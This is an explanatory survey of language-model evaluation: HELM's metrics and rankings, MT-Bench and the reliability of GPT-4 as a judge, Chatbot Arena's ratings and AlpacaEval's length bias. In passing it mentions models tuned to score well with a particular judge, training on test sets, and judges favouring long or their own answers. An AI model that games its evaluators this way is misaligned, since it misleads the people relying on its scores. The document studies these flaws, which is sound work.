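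A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when a change to the text should alter it. BoolQ and IMDB, a set of film reviews, come with contrast sets, which are texts that people have edited to change the correct answer. A model that always replies "yes" gets many original questions right but fails when the answer becomes "no". GPT-J, a small open model, had 55% accuracy on BoolQ but only 3.6% when it had to get every version of a question right. GLM, the most accurate model on IMDB, lost less than two percentage points when the software added typos but almost nine on the contrast set. Tests that use only automatic changes may therefore overstate how robust models are.

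#### Fairness

One of HELM's two fairness measures works like its robustness test, except that the software rewrites the input in African American English or changes the race or gender of the people in it. The measure again uses the worst result.

HELM's other fairness measure compares accuracy across groups when a dataset records who wrote the text or whom it mentions. On a collection of tweets, every model was worse at predicting African American English than White English. For OPT, an open 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, the error was 1.506 bits per byte on the White English tweets and 2.114 on the African American English tweets. Few datasets identify these groups, so HELM relies on rewriting for most scenarios.

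#### Bias

In HELM, fairness refers to how well a model performs a task for different groups, and bias refers to which groups appear in the text it writes. To measure bias, the software counts words from fixed lists, such as "she" and "daughter" for women and "he" and "son" for men, and calculates how far each group's share of these words is from equal. With 80 male words and 20 female ones, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each, so the bias is 0.3. The maximum for two groups is 0.5. A second measure counts these words only in texts that mention a particular profession, such as "mathematician", and averages the resulting bias over a list of professions.

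HELM's bias measures are crude. The lists for race contain surnames in three categories (White, Hispanic and Asian), so HELM does not count Black people. The names are also rare in the models' answers. If only one category appears, even once, the bias score is the maximum of 0.667, and nearly all the models got this score on NarrativeQA. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified.

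#### Toxicity

HELM sends each completion to Perspective API, a classifier that returns the probability that a text is toxic. It counts a completion as toxic if that probability is at least 0.5, and reports the share of toxic completions. The team knew that newer classifiers might be better, but preferred one whose flaws other researchers had already studied.

In 2022, HELM already used one model, Perspective API, to score the output of others. But Perspective API scores only one property of a text and does not measure whether an answer is correct or helpful.

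Toxicity rates were very low on most core scenarios, unsurprisingly, since many of these tasks ask for a single word or a short phrase. NarrativeQA had slightly higher rates than the other question-answering scenarios, at 2–3% for several models, perhaps because the classifier wrongly labels parts of stories as abuse. In the targeted evaluations, however, YaLM, a model from Yandex, produced toxic text for 15.7% of toxic prompts but only 2.8% of the others.

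#### Efficiency

Efficiency covers both training a model and using it. For training, HELM reports energy and carbon emissions. If the developer has not published the energy use, the team estimates it:

energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours of training × 1.1

GPT-J trained for five weeks on 128 chips at 283 watts each. With a factor of 1.1 for cooling and other overheads, that comes to 33.5 megawatt-hours and roughly 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

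The time a model takes to reply, the obvious measure for everyday use, also depends on the company's hardware and on how many other customers are waiting. HELM therefore gives two estimates. One removes the waiting time but keeps the company's own hardware and software, and the other shows how fast the model would be on standard hardware. The second is fairer to the models, but HELM could calculate it only for those whose design was public.

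### Scale, cost and main results

HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Ten were open for anyone to download, 17 were available through an API, and the owners of the other three gave the team access. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher are missing because the team had no access to them. Coverage of the core scenarios rose from 17.9% before HELM to 96.0%. The remaining runs failed for technical reasons, for instance because a model did not return probabilities.

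The HELM evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, with a total of 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. The commercial APIs cost $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 hours of GPU time. To keep costs down, the team used at most 1,000 test instances per scenario. They warn that, with so few instances and only three sets of examples, some differences between models may not be statistically significant.

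OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall. TNLG v2 came second, and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came third despite being a tenth the size of TNLG v2. Apart from smaller OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model were the only ones with instruction tuning, so Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning was an efficient way to improve accuracy. Larger models were consistently more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families.

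Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated, partly because of how HELM defines them. For example, a model cannot pass the robustness test on a question if it gets the original wrong. Other metrics added more information. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, even though both datasets test common-sense knowledge. Models with higher fairness scores tended to write text with more gender bias. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions matched common prejudices.

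### Prompt format and the meaning of "same conditions"

Each HellaSwag item gives the model a short, unfinished description and four possible endings, and the model has to choose the correct one. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that doesn't want a bath, and in the correct ending she wets the dog and it runs away again. The software can put each ending in a separate prompt and compare their probabilities, with or without adjusting for how probable each ending is on its own. It can also list all four endings with letters in a single prompt and have the model answer with a letter.

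| Model and dataset | Separate prompts | Separate, adjusted | All options with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B), HellaSwag | 79.1% | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| OPT (175B), OpenBookQA | 44.6% | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| Anthropic (52B), OpenBookQA | 44.4% | 55.8% | 69.6% |

On HellaSwag, OPT was one of the best models when each answer had its own prompt, but it did little better than guessing when one prompt listed all the answers with letters. This pattern makes sense because HellaSwag asks for a continuation of a text, which is what OPT learned to produce. The lettered prompt also included five solved examples, while the separate prompts had none.

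The choice of prompt format is a bigger problem for a leaderboard on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. OPT and Anthropic's model score almost the same when each answer is scored in a separate prompt, but they are nearly 39 points apart when the model chooses an answer by its letter. With each model's best format, the gap is 11 points. The best format for Anthropic's model was the worst for the other five models in this comparison.

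The wording of the prompt and the choice of solved examples also affected scores. With one choice of wording, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on the version of NaturalQuestions that includes the source passage, while BLOOM, a large open model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. On the same dataset, OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of solved examples. This spread was unusually large; for 24 of 28 models, the median difference between the best and worst set was less than 0.03.

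HELM tests models under the same conditions by giving each one the same prompt and the same number of examples. Bommasani and colleagues say they do this to evaluate the language model itself, rather than a system built for a particular task. But the same prompt can suit one model much better than another. For instance, HELM tested T0++ with five examples, although T0++'s developers had designed it for prompts without any.

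The alternative is to use the best prompt for each model. The results then depend on how long someone has searched for a good prompt, and companies have a reason to search harder for prompts that suit their own models. When Google compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU, which model came first depended on the prompting method.

Liang and colleagues chose simple prompts because they see a prompt as something a user writes and want models to respond well to ordinary wording. If a model needs a special format, that is a disadvantage for someone who types a question into it, but it matters much less to a company that can spend a week on one prompt and use it a million times. The team leaves open whether simple prompts or prompts tailored to each model are fairer, and recommends that developers state how others should test their models. Until they do, a lead that disappears with another reasonable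 format is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Mean win rate

HELM produces a table of scores for each model. Liang and colleagues argue that no single way of combining them can suit everyone, because a phone company may care most about efficiency and a hospital about calibration. People still want a ranking, but a plain average of exact match, F1 and ROUGE scores has no clear meaning.

HELM's early leaderboards scored models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over all scenarios. Only the order of the models on each scenario counts, so the scenarios can use different metrics.

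The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose that A and B are the only models, and A beats B in two of three scenarios. A's mean win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. Now someone adds two weaker models, C and D:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate (A and B only) | Mean win rate (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
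| B | 70 | 60 | 54 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 53 | – | 4/9 |
| D | 55 | 45 | 52 | – | 1/9 |

A beats all three other models in each of the first two scenarios and none in the third, so its average win rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. B beats two of the three in each of the first two scenarios and all three in the third, so its average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 7/9. B now ranks first, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed.

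The example also shows that the mean win rate does not account for the size of a win. A leads B by ten points in two scenarios and trails it by four in the third. But in the third, C and D score between A and B, so A loses to three models. The Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate points for every candidate ranked below it, has the same weakness.

The choice of models depended partly on what was available. Eight of the 30 models in the original study were general text models from OpenAI, several of them small, so every other model's win rate depended a good deal on how it compared with those eight.

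### Summaries that the scores could not tell apart

Mean win rate also cannot correct for a poor underlying metric. On CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, which had been standard tests of summarisation for years, Liang and colleagues found that the automatic scores largely missed differences in quality that they could see when reading the summaries. The ROUGE scores were also much lower than the quality of the summaries seemed to warrant. The highest ROUGE-2 score on XSUM was 17.9 out of 100, for TNLG v2. The scores still carried some information, since the models that did well on them mostly did well elsewhere.

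Part of the problem comes from how the datasets were made. XSUM's reference summaries are the first sentences of BBC articles, and the model receives only the rest of the article. If the first sentence contains a fact missing from the rest, a model can match it only by guessing. Earlier researchers had already filtered out many such cases. On CNN/DailyMail, almost all models did better with no solved examples than with one, and Liang and colleagues suspect that the poor summaries in the examples hurt performance.

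The team had no automatic metric for disinformation. They asked models to write headlines in support of claims such as "COVID-19 is a man-made disease", and paid crowdworkers to rate on a five-point scale how well each headline supported the claim. The average for text-davinci-002 was 4.2, compared with 3.6 for davinci, an older model without instruction tuning. Three people rated every text, at $5.50 per task, and the team had the time and money to evaluate only six of the 30 models.

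### HELM Lite and the end of active development

About a year later, the developers released a smaller benchmark on the same framework. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues describe the original as "conceptually elegant, comprehensive…but quite heavyweight". The new version has ten scenarios, measures only capabilities, and uses one set of solved examples instead of three. The developers dropped the robustness and fairness tests because their results had been so close to those for accuracy, and dropped calibration because probabilities are no longer available for many newer models. They also removed information retrieval, which was expensive to run, and added medicine, law and translation.

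By this time, many of the models were chat assistants, which tended to reply at length even when the examples showed one-word answers. The developers added an instruction to work out the pattern from the examples and follow their format. GPT-4 ranked first, but the newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it followed instructions less well. The developers accept that a person would not mind a correct answer in the wrong format, but they defend the penalty because a program might not be able to use such an answer.

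A small set of public tests is also easier to cheat on. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models on the test sets of all ten scenarios.

HELM was meant to be a "living benchmark", with new scenarios, metrics and models added over time. These additions continued for several years, and researchers also used the framework to test models for images, audio and medicine. But according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. The code and leaderboards remain available, and volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time, but they will not add new features or leaderboard results.

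The official leaderboards therefore no longer help anyone choose between the newest models. Researchers can still read the original prompts and completions, or score them again with other metrics. Repeating the tests is harder because companies withdraw old models. Cohere retired two of the 30 original models on 2 December 2022, 15 days after HELM's launch.

Other people can still run the software on new models, and the volunteers accept code for widely used models and scenarios. But many scenarios depend on outside services that may change without warning, so Stanford CRFM advises users to check that a scenario still works before relying on it.

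## MT-Bench: a language model as judge

MT-Bench covers conversation, which HELM's first version did not. LMSYS, a research collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, released it in June 2023. The benchmark consists of open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

### Better conversation, similar test scores

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues began *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by noting that people strongly preferred chat assistants to the base models they were built from, but the assistants did not always score better on tests like MMLU. The team compared Meta's LLaMA base models with chat models built on them, including their own Vicuna, which they trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

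| Model | Further training | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B (small training set) | 3,000 conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 52,000 single exchanges | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B | about 125,000 conversations | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Training on only 3,000 conversations more than doubled the smaller model's MT-Bench score but raised its MMLU score by just two points. GPT-4 gave the MT-Bench scores and had also written answers in those conversations, so the result is not independent evidence of what people prefer. Tuned models also did better on the older tests. Vicuna-13B gained five points on MMLU, and HELM's developers had already found that instruction-tuned models were among the most accurate.

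One example of the mismatch starts with an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both answered that the money supply increases. The team then asked both for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, as most people probably would, and called it accurate. But Vicuna had written that the purchases might push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

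### 80 questions, each with a follow-up

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the team chose the categories after two months of studying what people typed into Chatbot Arena, its public voting site. It then wrote the questions by hand.

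Every question has two turns, and the second depends on the first. In one writing question, the model has to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. The follow-up is "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." In a mathematics question, the model has to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then a value of x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a model that gets the first turn right already has the answer to the second.

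The follow-ups were harder for weaker models. Vicuna-7B averaged 6.69 on the first turn and 5.30 on the second, while GPT-4 scored about 9 on both.

### Three ways to use a judge

Zheng and colleagues described three judging modes:

| Mode | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers, labelled A and B | A short explanation, then A, B or a tie |
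| Single-answer grading | The question and one answer | A short explanation, then a score from 1 to 10 |
| Grading with a reference answer | The same as in either of the other modes, plus a stored answer | A verdict or a score, after comparing with the stored answer |

The standard prompts tell the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The pairwise prompt also tells it to ignore the order and length of the answers.

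Pairwise comparison takes many more judgments than single-answer grading when every model is compared with every other. Thirty models make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Each pair has 160 turns to compare, and the team showed the judge the answers in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won both times. Comparing every pair this way would take 435 × 160 × 2 = 139,200 judgments, while single-answer grading of the same 30 models would take 30 × 160 = 4,800.

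Single-answer grading may give the same score to two answers of slightly different quality. Scores can also shift if another model replaces the judge, because the new judge may grade more or less strictly. LMSYS still used this mode for its leaderboard because it was cheaper and simpler. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 grades.

A reference answer helps when a question has a correct solution, but someone has to produce it, and a wrong one can mislead the judge. It helps little with the Hawaii post, which could be written well in many ways.

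GPT-4 sometimes misjudged second-turn answers when the two turns were in separate prompts. In one case, the first question asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into activities for children, and the follow-up asked for a detailed plan for the second idea. Assistant A wrote a plan for its own second idea, which used a painting by Dalí. GPT-4 took "the second idea" to mean the other assistant's, which used the Mona Lisa, and marked A down. Putting both complete conversations in one prompt made such mistakes much less common.

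### Chatbot Arena and how votes become ratings

The team needed human verdicts to check a judge against. It got some from graders it recruited and others from Chatbot Arena, which had opened in spring 2023. A visitor to the site types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot affect it.

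*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The site showed closely matched models together more often, because those comparisons needed more votes to settle. It also filtered out conversations that named a model or its developer. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those in a business or a specialist field.

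The site has since become a company called Arena. It had collected more than three million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised its ranking. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the company's annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for results of paired comparisons. It gives each language model one number, R, and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model wins:

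P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 400-point lead wins 10 times out of 11. The 400 and the 10 come from chess ratings and only set the scale.

In practice, the votes are known and the ratings are not, so the software has to work backwards. Suppose that voters have compared three models. Of the 90 votes on A and B, 50 went to A and 20 to B, and 20 were ties. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so A has 60 wins and B has 30. The other two pairs have 100 votes each:

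| Pair | Wins after splitting ties | Observed share for the first model | Share predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 to 30 | 67% | 60% |
| B and C | 75 to 25 | 75% | 69% |
| A and C | 70 to 30 | 70% | 76% |

The votes on A and B alone would put A 120 points ahead, since 400 × log₁₀(60/30) = 120. Those on B and C would put B 191 points ahead of C. Together they imply that A should beat C 86% of the time, but voters preferred A only 70% of the time. No three ratings fit all these results exactly. The software therefore chooses the ratings that make the full set of votes most probable, by maximising this sum:

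Σ log P(winner beats loser), over all votes

If C's rating is fixed at 1,000, the best-fitting ratings are about 1,136 for B and about 1,204 for A. The last column of the table is calculated from these ratings.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. However, a single number cannot show that one language model is better at code and another at poetry. The ratings are also purely relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* finds that Arena's voters have become harder to please, but the ratings need not change if voters apply the higher standard to both answers.

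At first, LMSYS used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who may improve, better than the language models on the site, most of which stay the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the votes and gave more stable ratings. GPT-4 Turbo was then at the top with a rating of 1217, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1153. By the formula, this 64-point lead means voters would prefer GPT-4 Turbo to the June version 59% of the time.

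### The agreement study

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 questions from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They call these graders experts, but most were graduate students and did not necessarily specialise in the subjects of the questions. Each grader judged at least 20 questions, and the pay was $20 for 20 questions. The graders' instructions were similar to GPT-4's, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could also look at a reference solution.

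Agreement here means the probability that two graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The team calculated it in two ways. One calculation includes ties, and treats GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. The other leaves out every comparison in which either grader's verdict was a tie. These are the results for the first turn:

| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Random verdicts |
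|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The second turn gave similar figures, 85% and 82% without ties. People usually quote the 85%, but it leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert. The excluded comparisons are probably the harder ones, where the answers were close in quality or GPT-4 gave no clear verdict.

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from around 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. The average therefore depends heavily on which models are included, and these ranged from a base model that could barely hold a conversation to the best chat model of the time. For someone choosing between two good models, agreement is closer to 70%.

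The team repeated the test on 3,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had asked their own questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. The weaker judges score almost as high because the calculation leaves out their many ties. GPT-4 gave a clear verdict more often, so its figure covers 1,944 votes, while Claude's covers 1,475.

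Zheng and colleagues also trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 Arena votes. After this training, it reached 85.5% on the same test, again without ties, even though it was poor at reasoning and mathematics. A judge can evidently score in this range without being able to solve the hardest questions itself.

When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably missed something that GPT-4 pointed out, while others may just have found its argument persuasive. The experiment's results can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

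### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues explain this with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is 2/3.

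The same thing happens in a large group. Let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer. Two randomly chosen people agree if both pick that answer or both pick the other one:

agreement between two people = q² + (1 − q)²

agreement between a person and a judge that always picks the popular answer = q

If 90% of people prefer one answer, two random people agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always picks that answer agrees with a random person 90% of the time. Two people agree less often because either of them may have a different taste or make a mistake, whereas a comparison with the judge includes only one person.

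An agreement of 85% against 81% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 graded better than an expert. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 and individual experts with the majority vote on each question. With ties excluded, the experts matched the majority 90% of the time on the first turn, and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. This comparison probably favors the experts, since each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.

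A later check by Chiang and colleagues was less favourable to the judge. Two Berkeley graduate students re-graded a sample of Arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, spending three to five minutes on each and using a search engine to check facts.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Two experts | GPT-4 and each expert | Arena voters and each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 81.0%, 78.5% | 72.8%, 77.8% |
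| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4% | 76.3%, 79.3% | 73.8%, 83.1% |

GPT-4's agreement no longer exceeded that between experts in either comparison, although it came very close in one. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, so a judge can agree well with casual voters and still miss the errors they miss.

### Errors in mathematics

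Mathematics is a harder test for a judge because a verdict can be wrong regardless of what people prefer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct.

| What the judge did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Graded with the standard prompt | 14 of 20 |
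| Solved the problem in the same prompt before grading | 6 of 20 |
| Graded with a reference answer that it had written separately | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded. In one, Benjamin buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. The two models being judged answered $115 and $295. As the judge, GPT-4 correctly worked out the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked that answer correct. When the team gave it the question alone, it answered $280.

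The answers in the prompt evidently influenced GPT-4's arithmetic when it acted as judge, which also explains why telling it to solve the problem first did not fully help. On a question about how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, GPT-4 copied one model's faulty solution almost word for word, got 20 instead of the 19 it had found when working alone, and marked the correct answer wrong. The reference method has the judge solve the problem before it sees the answers, and then includes that solution in the grading prompt.

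Twenty judgments on ten questions are too few to give a precise error rate, though the drop from 14 to 3 is large. The method also works only if the judge can solve the problem. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning turns. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A model that solved one of these problems correctly could lose points for disagreeing with the reference.

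Krumdick and colleagues then corrected the references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers written by professionals. Human graders marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers measured how well the judges agreed with the graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o compared two answers using its own solution as the reference, its kappa was 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly.

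References written by people improved every judge, and a small model with such references could grade better than GPT-4o without them. This helps anyone with a limited budget, since they can reuse an expert's reference for every later model. But each question in the finance set took about an hour to write and check.

### From agreement to replacing people

Zheng and colleagues concluded that a judge is a "scalable and explainable" way to approximate human preferences. To get from their results to a judge that can stand in for people, one needs several premises:

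| Premise | Did the study test it? |
|---|---|
| On these questions, GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other | Yes, with six models and 58 graders |
| The same holds for other questions and other people | Partly, with 3,000 Arena votes |
| The same holds for later models, including ones as good as the judge | No |
| Over many questions, disagreements cancel out, so judges and people rank models alike | Partly, with rankings of six and nine models |
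| Human preference is what the evaluation should measure | No, the paper assumes it |

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for clear verdicts. GPT-4 and people also produced similar average win rates, which supports the fourth premise. But disagreements cancel out only if they are random, and the team found signs that model judges favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and perhaps their own answers.

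The third premise matters most to a developer, who wants to test models that did not exist at the time of the study. In 2023, GPT-4 was the strongest of the models whose answers it graded. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that a judge becomes much less reliable when the questions are too hard for it. This is more likely when the models under test are stronger than the judge. Developers can also train a model to do well with a particular judge, and agreement measured before that training may not hold afterwards.

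Whether preference is the right standard depends on the task. It is hard to think of a better standard for a travel blog post, but it is clearly the wrong one for the price of Benjamin's books, where a voter who prefers $295 is mistaken. Zheng and colleagues recommended using judges alongside the older tests. They acknowledged that their study largely ignored safety and that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in one verdict.

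### Why the top scores stopped separating models

In June 2023, MT-Bench separated models well, with GPT-4 scoring 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. But near the top, its ranking already differed from that of Arena's voters. Claude v1 scored 7.90, slightly below GPT-3.5, while the voters put Claude 48 rating points ahead.

Less than a year later, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tested how well MT-Bench distinguished 20 leading models. They counted two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, or about 43 of 190. Arena-Hard, their own benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, separated 87.4%. MT-Bench still ranked the models in a similar order to Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

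MT-Bench averages can't always separate strong models, partly because each average rests on only 160 grades. If those grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 and are treated as independent, the average has a margin of error of about 0.23 in either direction, so the intervals for two models averaging 9.0 and 9.4 would overlap. Grades are also capped at 10, so better answers to questions that already earn a 9 or 10 barely change the average.

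Many everyday questions are also too easy to show a difference between models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 97% of 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but on 53% of prompts about film recommendations. Li and colleagues therefore selected prompts that were specific, complex or technical, and compared every model with a fixed opponent instead of scoring each one separately. Their test cost about $20 per model, twice as much as MT-Bench.

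A judge's overall grades can reach a ceiling on other material too. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports that a judge's scores for qualities such as faithfulness and completeness no longer helped to choose between newer models that summarised contracts and other documents.

MT-Bench is now mainly a research tool. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses it to compare similar models trained on preferences in different ways, to see whether a method helps at all. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses it to study the judges themselves, by having five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade their own and each other's answers. The human votes and GPT-4's old verdicts are public, so researchers can also analyse them without running any models.

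Newer scores are not directly comparable with those of 2023. *SP^2DPO*, for instance, changed the prompt so that the judge returns a number without an explanation. A model that scores 8.5 with another judge or prompt is not necessarily worse than the GPT-4 that scored 8.99.

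## AlpacaEval and the correction for answer length

Like MT-Bench, AlpacaEval uses a language model as judge, but it compares each model's answers with those of the same baseline model instead of grading each answer separately. A later version added a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

### From AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval

Developers often train chat models on people's choices between two answers. Collecting these choices is slow and expensive, so *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator in which language models choose instead. The simulator combined GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 with various prompts to make 13 judges. As a pool, they matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the simulator and $300 with crowdworkers.

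The team also needed prompts to test the trained models. It had records of what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford, but could not publish them for privacy reasons. It therefore combined parts of five public test sets into 805 instructions that resembled the demo's. The instructions include "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" and a request for help improving handwriting. Across 11 systems, win rates on these instructions correlated closely with win rates on 200 real prompts from the demo. Most of the instructions are simple, and none has a follow-up.

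AlpacaEval turned this test into a public benchmark with a leaderboard. A model answers all 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with the fixed opponent's, in random order. The win rate is the average preference for the tested model:

win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

In the first version, p was 1 if the judge preferred the tested model's answer and 0 if it preferred the opponent's. In version 2.0, p is the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the tested model's answer. If the probabilities on three instructions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is their average, 60%.

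The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, explains the other changes. In the first version, GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of text-davinci-003. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% and Claude 88.4%, which left little room for better models to score higher. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. GPT-4's win rate falls to 23.6%, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent and the judge.

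### Why longer answers win

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their content warrants. In the AlpacaFarm data, the simulated graders preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, and people preferred it 62% of the time. The developers did not correct for length at first because people and models seemed to have similar preferences. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page warned that it was unclear whether wordier answers were more useful in practice.

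These percentages alone don't show a bias, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. To rule this out, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and placed the rephrased list before the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 in 2 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

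As a judge, GPT-4 resisted this crude padding but still favored detailed answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to "Answer with as much detail as possible." Against the same model's ordinary answers, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

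The AlpacaEval documentation reports a check on agreement figures. The developers had four people judge the same pairs of answers for about 650 instructions, then compared the majority judgment with those of several graders, including a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Grader | Agreement with the majority | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's first prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
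| One person | 65.7% | 1.00 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |

The rule comes within four percentage points of a person on individual answers without using their content, but it ranks the models badly. The correlations are rough because they come from only nine models, but the difference is large enough to show that a grader can do well on individual answers for a reason that is nearly useless for comparing models.

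Training on preferences can also make answers longer. In AlpacaFarm, the average answer grew from 278 to 570 characters when the software generated 16 answers and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. In another test, the team limited ChatGPT to 1,000 characters so that its answers would be about as long as the others. Crowdworkers then gave it a win rate of 52.9%, below the 55.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human choices. The team suspected that the length limit was the reason.

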